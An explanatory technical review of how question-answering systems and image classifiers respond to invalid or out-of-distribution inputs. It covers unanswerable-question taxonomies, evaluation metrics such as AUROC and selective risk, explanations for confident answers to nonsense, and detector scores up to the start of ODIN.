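# Detecting invalid and out-of-distribution inputs in question answering and image classification

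## What is an invalid input, and what does a detector do?

An input is invalid if none of the answers a system can give is right. Suppose a chess program has to find White's best move on a board with two white kings. The rules of chess cover only positions in which each side has exactly one king, so there is no best move, but the program can only output moves, so it will output one. Or suppose someone gives a system that answers questions about pictures a photograph of a picnic with no horse in it, and asks "What color is the horse?" The system may well answer "brown" with high confidence. Likewise, a traffic sign classifier given a picture of a cat will name a traffic sign.

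Researchers who work on question answering call such inputs unanswerable questions, meaning questions that the given text or picture cannot settle, while those who work on image classification speak of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. A common remedy is a detector, a rule that scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A detector also rejects some inputs that the system would have answered correctly, and researchers disagree about how to count these rejections.

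### Reasonable inputs and accepted inputs

The chess board and picnic examples come from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) uses five sets to describe systems that learn from examples. *X* contains the reasonable inputs for the task, each of which has at least one good output, and *Y* contains all those good outputs. The corpus *C* is ideally a representative sample of *X*, but in practice it often leaves out large parts. The builders divide *C* at random into a training set and a test set, and the system uses the training set to learn a function Φ(*x*, *y*) that estimates how good the output *y* is for the input *x*. *I* contains every input the finished program accepts, which is any input of the right form. For each one, the program returns the *y* with the highest Φ(*x*, *y*) from its own set of outputs,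 *O*.

An input is invalid if it lies in *I* but outside *X*. The procedure does not check for invalid inputs, since some member of *O* always ranks highest. Testing does not reveal how the procedure handles inputs missing from *C* either, because the test set also comes from *C*.

| Set | Chess program | ImageNet classifier | Question answering from a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, reasonable inputs | positions that could plausibly come up in a game | all reasonable images | a text and a question that the text answers |
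| *I*, accepted inputs | any placement of pieces on the board | any array of pixels | any pair of character strings |
| *C*, corpus | the games the program learned from | ImageNet's photographs | a collection of texts with questions and answers |
| *Y*, useful outputs | moves | every category of object that appears in images | plausible answers to such questions |
| *O*, possible outputs | moves | the ImageNet categories | character strings |

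The gap between *X* and *I* can be enormous. Each of the 64 squares of a chess board can hold one of twelve pieces or nothing, so there are 13⁶⁴ possible boards, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has exactly one king of each colour. Davis remarks that a human gives a better answer than the best chess program for the vast majority of possible boards, though for none that occur in practice.

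An input can also be invalid because its right label is not one the classifier can give. For example, researchers commonly use ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes. Davis counts every reasonable image as a member of *X*, so a clear photograph of an object outside these classes belongs to *X*, but its right label lies in *Y* and not in *O*. The difference between the two kinds of invalid input doesn't matter to the person who receives the answer, and this photograph is as invalid for the classifier as the two-king board is for the chess program. The cat shown to the traffic-sign classifier can be invalid in either way, depending on how broadly one defines the task.

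Davis's extreme case is a neural network by Lample and Charton (2019) that takes a mathematical function and returns its indefinite integral. The network can only return elementary functions, which combine arithmetic, trigonometric and exponential functions and their inverses. Most complicated functions, such as sin(sin *x*), have no elementary integral, and the correct output would be a statement that none exists. The corpus contained only functions with elementary integrals, so the network scored almost perfectly on its test set, but it would almost never be right on complicated functions from outside the corpus.

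The mismatch is harder to see with text, because *O* contains every string, including, in principle, "the text doesn't say". However, a wrong string can look like a good one. Davis reproduces an example from SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. According to the sentence provided, Schuenemann and colleagues concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is who discovered *Y. pestis*. The sentence contains a name that would fit the question, but it is the wrong answer.

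### Thirteen ways for a question about a picture to fail

Davis sorts unanswerable visual questions into thirteen categories by why they can't be answered. He drew partly on *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019), which lists nine reasons people answer the same visual question differently, including a poor image and an answer missing from the picture.

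Four of his categories cover facts about the scene that can't be determined from the photograph. The detail may be too fine (whether a woman at the picnic is wearing lipstick), hidden (whether there is lemonade in a lidded pitcher), or outside the frame (what casts the shadow on the blanket). A spatial relation may also be unclear (which of two women is taller). *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned these four categories into instructions for annotators, who wrote unanswerable yes-or-no questions about crowded photographs. One question asks whether all five people at a ribbon-cutting are wearing black shoes, when two visibly are and the other three have their shoes out of sight.

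Three more categories depend on what kind of information a photograph carries. A viewer with the right knowledge could probably tell in which decade someone took the picnic photograph. The photograph happens not to show what the people ate, though other photographs do show such things. Hardly any photograph could show whether a woman has perfect pitch. Davis admits that the boundaries depend on the viewer, since anyone who recognizes the woman may happen to know about her pitch. By convention, he and his colleagues count a question as unanswerable if an average person could not answer it just by looking.

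Davis thinks the best reply for all seven of these categories is that it is impossible to tell, or "I can't judge" if a better-informed viewer might be able to answer.

When a question rests on a false premise, as the horse question does in assuming a horse, the reply should instead deny the premise. Ideally, it should also clear up the confusion behind it, for instance by pointing out that the "boots" in the question are black sandals. Such questions are still used as tests. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) generates them from templates, such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of a present one, and tests the Qwen3-VL models on them. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, still frequently invent answers to unanswerable visual questions, as Davis described.

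If the image is bad, the system should reply that there is a problem with the picture. Bad images are common among photographs taken by blind people. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave annotators of such photographs separate labels for an unsuitable image and for a question that the image cannot answer. The last four categories are questions that have nothing to do with the picture (asking for the capital of Alaska), utterances that are not questions (a caller announcing another try), nonsense (asking what the rug ate for lunch) and gibberish made of invented words. For all four, Davis would have the system ask "What are you talking about?" or "Are you OK?"

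The Alaska case shows that whether an input is valid depends on the task. A general-purpose assistant would be right to answer "Juneau". The question is unanswerable only for a system that has to answer from the picture.

Questions about text can be unanswerable in fewer ways than questions about images. Text can't be blurry or cut off by the edge of a frame, and if a question has an answer, language can almost always express it. Davis finds that some of the questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 can in fact be answered, and that the rest all involve some kind of false premise.

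### When garbage in, garbage out is good enough

Davis grants that a builder may sometimes ignore invalid inputs. The team behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, can be entirely confident that people will use it only for actual games. An actual game never produces a board with two white kings, so the team would be wasting its time if it made the program handle one.

Few systems are guaranteed to receive only valid inputs once they are in use. Davis reports that 28% of the questions in VizWiz are unanswerable. A program that crashes on an invalid input is a nuisance, but one that returns a plausible answer is worse, because the user has no warning that anything went wrong. Davis compares this to a compiler, the program that turns source code into executable code, producing random executable code whenever the source contained a syntax error, which would be a disaster.

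The argument is stronger when people act on the answers. Anyone about to take an expensive or risky step needs to know how far to trust the information. The system's builder can rarely foresee who that will be, because a mistranslation or a wrong name may end up on the web and spread. Davis imagines a photograph of a tall, thin man shaking hands with a terrorist, and a user who asks what Obama is doing with the terrorist. If the system answers that Obama is shaking hands with the terrorist, it confirms a falsehood that the user, maliciously or not, put into the question.

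Another reason, and the main one in the literature Davis reviewed, is that unanswerable questions test how much a system understands. Davis cautions that a system that handles them well may have learned superficial cues that give such questions away. This concern was justified, since *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a common weakness of benchmarks in which models can recognize unanswerable questions from the wording alone, without the image. Conversely, a system that answers "brown" may understand horses but not know how to handle a trick question, like schoolchildren who guess when they do not expect one.

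Invalid inputs also affect comparisons of AI systems with people or with ordinary software. Davis writes that the claim chess programs always analyse a board better than humans needs a very small asterisk. He considers the claim that Lample and Charton's network outperforms the program Mathematica at integration more false than true. He also mentions that invalid inputs might help in training, based on one result. Mahendru and colleagues (2017) found that adding unanswerable questions to the training data improved their system on questions that require compositional reasoning.

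His last reason connects with the thirteen categories, because someone who can tell which information is missing, and why, can take steps to get it. A robot looking at the picnic could move its camera, push an obstacle aside, wait until the people stand up, or ask. Tripathi (2026) based a benchmark, *VB*, on this idea. For each item, the model has to judge whether something is visible in a photograph and give a reason code, because the remedy depends on the reason. If an object is behind another one, the remedy is to remove the blocker; if it is outside the frame, to change the viewpoint; and if it is too far away, to move closer.

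### Invalid, out-of-distribution, answered wrongly

An input can be invalid, out-of-distribution (OOD), or answered wrongly, and these three properties are easy to confuse. Validity depends on the task and the available answers, OOD status depends on the training data, and whether the answer is wrong depends on the particular model. Two models with the same training data will make different mistakes. The three properties can occur in different combinations.

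| Input | Source | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | in-distribution | right | an ordinary photograph of a dog; the classifier outputs "dog" |
| valid | in-distribution | wrong | an ordinary photograph of a dog; the classifier outputs "cat" |
| valid | OOD | right | a pencil sketch of a dog, after training on photographs; "dog" |
| valid | OOD | wrong | the same sketch; "plane" |
| invalid | OOD | wrong | a cat in front of the traffic-sign classifier |
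| invalid | in-distribution | wrong | a question from the same collection as the training questions that its text, through an annotator's slip, does not answer |

An answer to an invalid input is never right, so the two remaining combinations never occur. The system can still handle such an input properly if a detector rejects it or the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer in its own response.

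A detector that rejected every sketch would discard the ones a model classifies correctly, and better models classify more of them correctly. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the methods it compared classified only 12% to 15% of them correctly. Later models do much better. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested CLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures, after removing some 8.3 million sketch-like pictures from its training data. CLIP still classified 43% of the sketches correctly, against 62% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model that learns without labels, reports a gain of 6 points on the sketches over the model's predecessor.

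Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two kinds of OOD input. Covariate shift changes a picture's appearance but not its label, while semantic shift introduces a class that the model has no label for. Only semantic shift makes an input invalid. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, also count uncertain labels and a changed mix of subgroups as types of OOD data.

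Under covariate shift, it is not even clear where OOD begins. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the small photographs in CIFAR-10 step by step. A standard network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from two to four. Nothing in this series marks where the pictures leave the training distribution. But the network's answer for each picture is either right or wrong, so Guérin and colleagues propose testing detectors on finding wrong answers, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection.

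### A score and a threshold

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) describes a detector as a scoring function *S* and a threshold *t*. The detector accepts an input *x* if *S*(*x*) ≥ *t* and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score for a classifier is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts an image that a traffic-sign classifier labels "stop" with a probability of 0.97. It rejects a photo of a cat if the classifier's top probability is 0.55, but accepts the photo if that probability is 0.93, which is a false accept.

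A classifier's confidence score does not measure whether an input is valid. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that has a feature distinguishing cats from dogs, while an ordinary but ambiguous input can score low.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* why accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is invalid, a detector that never rejects anything is right 99% of the time. They use the AUROC instead, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random valid input scores higher than a random invalid one. Suppose three valid inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two invalid ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The valid input scores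 higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, the false-accept rate when 95% of valid inputs are kept. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the chance that an OOD input passes at that threshold. If a threshold accepts 95 of 100 valid inputs and 60 of 200 OOD inputs, the rate is 30%. Readers need to check how each paper computes it. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of valid inputs they lose, and that papers cite one another across the two conventions without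 mentioning the difference. For the same detector, a threshold that catches 190 of the 200 OOD inputs might reject 40 of the 100 valid ones, giving a figure of 40%.

Both measures describe only the detector. Describing the whole system requires coverage and selective risk, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines for a classifier that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Xia and Bouganis extend selective risk to also count every accepted OOD input as an error, and they allow the two kinds of error to be weighted differently.

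Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, 900 valid and 100 invalid, and would answer 780 of the valid ones correctly. Without a detector, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 220/1,000, or 22%. With a detector, the model accepts 800 inputs: 700 valid ones it answers correctly, 60 valid ones it answers incorrectly, and 40 invalid ones. Coverage falls to 80% (some studies count only valid inputs, which would make it 760/900, or 84%). Selective risk falls to 100/800, or 12.5%, but users no longer get 80 of the correct answers.

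A perfect detector of invalid inputs would accept all 900 valid inputs and reject the rest. It would keep every correct answer, but it would also keep the model's 120 mistakes on valid inputs, so selective risk would be 120/900, or 13.3%, slightly worse than with the imperfect detector. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) makes the same objection to OOD detection in general, that even a perfect detector does not remove the classifier's errors on in-distribution inputs.

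## Why do models answer inputs that have no right answer?

A system needs a detector only because its model would otherwise answer invalid inputs. Researchers have offered three main explanations for this behavior: the model has to output something, its training contained no invalid inputs, and it relies on cues that remain in an input after the meaning is gone.

### The output is forced

Most AI systems have to pick their output from a fixed set, like the chess program that can only output moves. Davis observes that if something is wrong with the input, the choice often depends more on that set than on the input. In January 2020 he asked Google Translate for the Hebrew of "margialigoelntest farbitlangefs", two words he had made up, and got a phrase that means "many spy bandits".

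In a classifier, the probabilities hide the problem. The network first computes a number for each class *k*, the logit *f*ₖ. The softmax function then turns the logits of all *K* classes into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / (exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*_K))

Softmax probabilities always sum to one and depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10. If the second set is low because the picture looks like none of the classes, the softmax discards that information. It also exaggerates small differences, because the exponential function grows quickly. Doubling the first set to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 87%.

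Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it random noise. Its top probability (the maximum softmax probability, or MSP) averaged 91% on the noise. It averaged 92% on printed characters, higher than the 86% average on digits the network got wrong. However, 91% was a rather low score for this network. Noise tended to score lower than real digits, and the MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

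The network outputs a digit because its only possible outputs are the ten digits. This doesn't explain the 91% probability, since a softmax over ten equal logits would give each digit 10%.

### Confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced the high confidence to the architecture. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. While the same units have positive inputs, each output of the network is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant, *f*ₖ(*x*) = *v*ₖ·*x* + *a*ₖ. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it.

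Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class *k* is α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ, so the gap between the highest logit and the others grows linearly with α, and the top probability approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes whose logits differ by 0.2α, the top probability is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and more than 99.99% at α = 50.

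The proof works for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have the same *v*ₖ in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit.

A softmax alone does not make a network confident on inputs far from its training examples. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which end in a softmax too, but whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with the distance to each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*.

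The theorem's practical importance is less clear, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a real picture can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. To see what happens within these limits, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the permitted range. Four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images. Networks were less confident on noise that had not gone through this procedure. The mean top probability was 83% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but only 46% for their digit classifier, about half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured with a different network and a different kind of noise. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because they are not piecewise linear.

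### Training contains no invalid inputs

When someone asks the color of a horse that isn't in the picture, a model that answers in words could reply that there is no horse. But Davis points out that in most collections of visual questions, every question is relevant to its picture and answerable from it. A system trained on such a collection always answers, because every example it learned from called for an answer.

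*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into two propositions about mirages, which are confident answers about an image that the user did not supply or that is not the one in question.

The first proposition concerns models that ignore the image. Let *V* be the image, *Q* the question and *A* the right answer. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −log *p*(*A* | *Q*, *V*). The lowest possible loss is the entropy *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one knows both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can at best reach *H*(*A* | *Q*). The difference between the two is

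*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds once one knows the question.

Suppose the training data contain many photographs of bananas with the question "What color is the banana?", and the answer is "yellow" for 90% of them and "green" for the rest. A model that always identifies the color from the photograph with certainty has a loss of 0, while one that ignores the photographs and always gives "yellow" a probability of 90% and "green" 10% has a loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If 99% of the bananas were yellow, the lowest possible loss without using the photographs would be only 0.06. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not change these numbers.

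Ahmed and colleagues note that this proves only that the loss doesn't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training produces one. They suspect that training often does, because the language part of a vision-language model has already been trained extensively on text. It predicts many answers well from the start, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

They asked five models questions from ten domains, such as chest X-rays and scanned documents, without showing them the images. This measures the mutual information only indirectly. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of the questions were multiple choice. On those, at least one of the five models was right 61% of the time, while five random guesses would have included the right answer 70% of the time. Seeing the image raised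 accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. The first proposition is therefore a plausible explanation for some domains and a poor one for others.

The second proposition applies even to a model that reads images perfectly. The loss is an average over the training data, in which every question comes with the right image. Two models that behave identically on such pairs have the same loss, even if one of them declines when the image is blank and the other makes something up. Training leaves this behaviour open, but the model still has to produce some response. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it responds as if it had averaged over the images that usually come with the question:

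*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σᵥ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*),

where *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is how likely the model's training makes image *v* for question *q*. If one image is far more likely than the rest, the model answers as if it had seen that one. Given a black image and a question about where the colon is most prominent, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed it in the upper right quadrant.

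In the banana example, the average is 90% "yellow", which matches the output of the model that never uses photographs. So a mirage on a blank image doesn't show that a model ignores images in general.

The second proposition combines a mathematical fact, that the loss does not determine the model's behaviour, with an assumption, that the model fills in an image. Ahmed and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that medical images enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so a filled-in image should usually show a disease. Consistent with this, earlier work found that mirages lean towards alarming findings.

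An experiment supports the first half of this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, using only questions paired with the right images. Its accuracy on valid inputs rose from 49% to 56%, but the share of invalid inputs that it answered with a mirage rose from 45% to 96%. The initial 45% is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the explanation, though. If nothing in the original training had affected the model's behaviour on invalid inputs, it would be unlikely to handle more than half of them acceptably.

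Hein and colleagues had already tried the reverse with image classifiers, adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. For the CIFAR-10 network, the mean top probability on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the value when all ten classes are equally likely, and the error rate on ordinary test images stayed at 8.9%. On photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data and look plainly different from it, the top probability fell from 80% to 33%. But training on noise did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, and the top probability there stayed at 76%.

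### Cues that survive when the meaning is gone

A model can also answer a meaningless input because the input still contains whatever the model relies on. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this on BERT and its relatives, then the leading models for classifying text. They mainly studied RoBERTa, which they trained on three tasks. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase detection, it predicts whether two texts mean the same, and in sentiment analysis, whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

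They turned valid inputs into nonsense with nine "destructive transformations", so that none of the labels should apply. For tasks with two texts, they changed only one. Four transformations reorder a text's words. Another four use the model's gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the output, then remove, replace or copy words based on those estimates. The last uses a statistical translation system, trained on sentence pairs that share a label, to write a second sentence from the first. The result has word combinations typical of the label but is usually ungrammatical and out of context.

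The table shows how many of the transformed inputs crowd workers judged incomprehensible, and how often RoBERTa kept its original label on MNLI, one of two inference datasets. For the two transformations that copy words from the first sentence, the last column gives the share of pairs RoBERTa labeled as entailment.

| Transformation | Change to the text | Judged invalid | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
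| Sort | words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79% |
| Reverse | words in reverse order | 96% | 77% |
| Shuffle | random order, with no original word pair left intact | 94% | 79% |
| CopySort | the first sentence, sorted, replaces the second | 95% | 90% (entailment) |
| Replace | random words replace the least important half | 91% | 63% |
| Repeat | important words replace the least important half | 100% | 50% |
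| Drop | the least important half disappears | 86% | 69% |
| CopyOne | one important word of the first sentence replaces the second | 100% | 80% (entailment) |
| PBSMT | the translation system writes the second sentence | 80% | 57% |
| None | – | 8% | – |

If RoBERTa labelled the altered inputs at random, it would keep its original label 33% of the time. In one example, it correctly assigned a 99% probability that a sentence about the need for distinctions in reviewing history entails "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past". After Gupta and colleagues sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, producing "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", the probability was still 97%.

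The other datasets gave similar results. Averaged over the transformations that change word order, RoBERTa kept its original label on 80% to 89% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Its average confidence was between 92% and 99% on nonsense of all kinds, only slightly below the 98% or more it had on intact text. But when Gupta and colleagues asked people to reconstruct the nonsense as best they could and then label it, their accuracy fell close to chance, from 77% to 35% for inference and from 83% to 49% for sentiment.

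Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences and tested it on normal text. Compared with a model trained on normal text, it reached 97% of the accuracy on MNLI and scored 92% instead of 94% on sentiment classification. The words alone, in any order, were nearly enough for these tasks. This is the first proposition of Ahmed and colleagues, with word order in place of the image. If word order adds little information about the label, a model that doesn't use it has almost the lowest possible loss.

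Better calibration did not help. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods of bringing a model's confidence into line with its accuracy. All three reduced the calibration error on MNLI, but RoBERTa kept its label about as often as before. They then compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Nonsense caught | Accuracy on valid MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 87.3% |
| threshold on the model's top probability | 29–58% | 83.4% |
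| training for low confidence on nonsense, then a threshold | 89–99% | 86.1% |
| training with "invalid" as an extra label | 95–99.8% | 85.4% |

The ranges cover the five collections. Training with an extra label for invalid inputs lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 on sentiment, and changed it by less than a point on the other three. Gupta and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the result when they report that training on invalid inputs makes models robust without a drop in performance.

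The last two remedies were also tested on the same nine transformations used in training. When Gupta and colleagues trained on a single transformation and tested on the others, detection rates varied widely. A model trained on shuffled text caught at least 98% of sorted, reversed and copied-and-sorted texts, but only 33% of texts with dropped words and 52% of texts from the translation system. A model trained on copied-and-sorted text caught about 1% of texts with dropped words and about 1% of texts with replaced words.

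### Does word salad still fool language models?

The BERT experiments tested older models that each learned a single task and chose from two or three labels, whereas current language models follow instructions and reply in free text. Later studies suggest that newer models handle scrambled text well, which makes the original result harder to interpret.

*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave large language models questions with the two facts needed to answer each one, and found that shuffling the words in those facts had minimal impact on performance. A model that reasons from the structured meaning of the facts should do much worse after shuffling, unless it can restore the word order first. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) makes such restoration credible, since GPT-4 could reconstruct sentences with the letters scrambled within each word, and could answer questions about a passage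 scrambled in this way.

If a model can repair a sentence, the sentence is not an invalid input for that model, and keeping the original label is correct. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) similarly suggests that models are insensitive to word order because language is redundant, with the words often implying most of what their order would add. The study found that models accept scrambled text when the order is less informative and easier to recover. This weakens the claim that such models fail to understand language, but it doesn't explain RoBERTa's 80% on CopyOne, where the second sentence is a single word and has no order to restore.

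For some tasks, word order hardly matters. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which language model had written a text. The classifiers were about as accurate on text with its words shuffled, because each model's choice of words identifies it.

A fair repetition of the word-salad study would have to let the system reject the input. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) includes such a test, in which a system must either classify the sentiment of a shuffled film review or reject it as far-OOD, meaning plainly different from the training data. The prompt requires the language model to begin its response with "Yes" or "No", so the model must still choose a label, as a classifier does, and any rejection has to come from a separate estimate of confidence.

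### Would more data or a larger model help?

None of the three explanations implies that more data of the same kind will help. Training a classifier on another million photographs of dogs and cats doesn't give it a way to output "neither", show it an invalid input, or make any cue that worked before less useful. The experiment in which mirages rose from 45% to 96% suggests that such data can even do harm.

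If models answer invalid inputs partly because they saw none in training, adding some to the training data should help, and it did in all three sets of experiments. But it helped most with the kinds of invalid input that were added, such as noise images and shuffled sentences. When Ahmed and colleagues added blank images, the model stopped producing mirages on blank images but still answered 92% of questions that came with a wrong image.

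Nothing in these explanations suggests that larger models would do much better. Hein and colleagues' theorem holds for ReLU networks of any size, and the two propositions concern the loss that an ideal model would reach, regardless of its number of parameters. A larger model might even learn superficial cues more efficiently. In the word-salad study, BERT-large kept its label on 69% of nonsense inputs, compared with 67% for BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large kept its label on 74%, compared with 72% for RoBERTa-base.

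The Qwen2.5-VL models go against this expectation. Their mirage rate falls from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Larger models may generalize better from any examples of declining to answer in their training data, or they may be better at detecting that an image is the wrong one. BERT could not report that an input was nonsense, because it had no label for that.

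### Not knowing what to do with a trick question

Davis's comparison with schoolchildren who guess at a trick question suggests that a model may also answer because it has learned the wrong way to respond, even if it can detect that something is wrong. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" would encourage this, and training on reasoning problems that all have solutions might too.

Some evidence suggests that models encode more about whether an input is valid than their answers show. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that language models consistently give a low probability to odd phrases such as "drinkable cold laptops", though this doesn't mean they are sensitive to what makes a phrase odd. Ahmed and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the model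 had any training to decline invalid inputs. The classifier separated valid from invalid inputs with an AUROC of up to 0.83.

The mirage rate also changed with the instruction when the model and images stayed the same. Instructing the model to answer directly doubled the rate from 45% to 90%, and on blank images it reached 99.8%. A prompt that emphasized evidence lowered the overall rate to 31%. A black image is no harder to recognize under one prompt than another, so much of the failure on blank images must come from the model's choice of response.

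This can't be the whole explanation for images that are wrong but look right, such as another patient's chest X-ray. After Ahmed and colleagues trained the model to decline every kind of invalid input in their test, it produced no mirages on blank images but still produced them on 17% of wrong images from the same domain. By then it had seen thousands of examples of how to respond, so the remaining errors are more likely failures to notice the mismatch.

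## How do detectors for image classifiers work?

An image classifier always outputs one of its classes, but the numbers it computes along the way may still differ between valid and invalid inputs. The network first turns a picture *x* into a feature vector *h*(*x*), the list of activations in its second-to-last layer. The final layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class to get the logits *f*ₖ. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the features, the logits or the probabilities.

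Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they leave a trained classifier unchanged, while others change how the network learns. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet) but were trained with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe, so the older scores remain relevant.

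### Scores from the outputs

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), max *p*ₖ, requires only the classifier's output. It detects invalid inputs to the extent that their logits are closer together than those of valid inputs, but like any softmax probability, it ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.84, and so do logits of 13, 11 and 10.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size of the logits:

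*S*(*x*) = log(exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*_K))

This is the negative of what they call the energy, so valid inputs should have low energy and a high score. For the two sets of logits above, the energy scores are 3.17 and 13.17. In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit minus the energy score. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the logarithm is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17, so the MSP is exp(−0.17), or about 0.84. Valid inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score than invalid ones, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between them.

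Liu and colleagues argue that training gives valid inputs high scores because each step raises the logit of the right class and lowers the others. This is only a tendency, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine how high a valid input's logits should be, and nothing guarantees that an invalid input's logits will be lower. Hein and colleagues studied straight lines leading away from the training data. Along these lines, the energy score grows without limit whenever the top logit does.

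The energy score can also be misleading when there are many classes. If one of 1,000 logits is 11 and the rest are 0, the MSP is 98% and the energy score is 11.0. If all 1,000 logits are 5, the MSP is 0.1%, but the energy score is 11.9. A picture that looks slightly like every class can therefore get a higher energy score than one that clearly matches a single class. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the energy score let through fewer OOD images on average, but the MSP had a higher AUROC on textures and house numbers.

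### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the picture

Liang, Li and Srikant had earlier kept the softmax and tried to get more out of it. Their detector, ODIN, which they describe in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divides the logits by a temperature *T*:

*S*(*x*; *T*) = maxₖ exp(*f*ₖ/*T*) / (exp(*f*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*f*_K/*T*))

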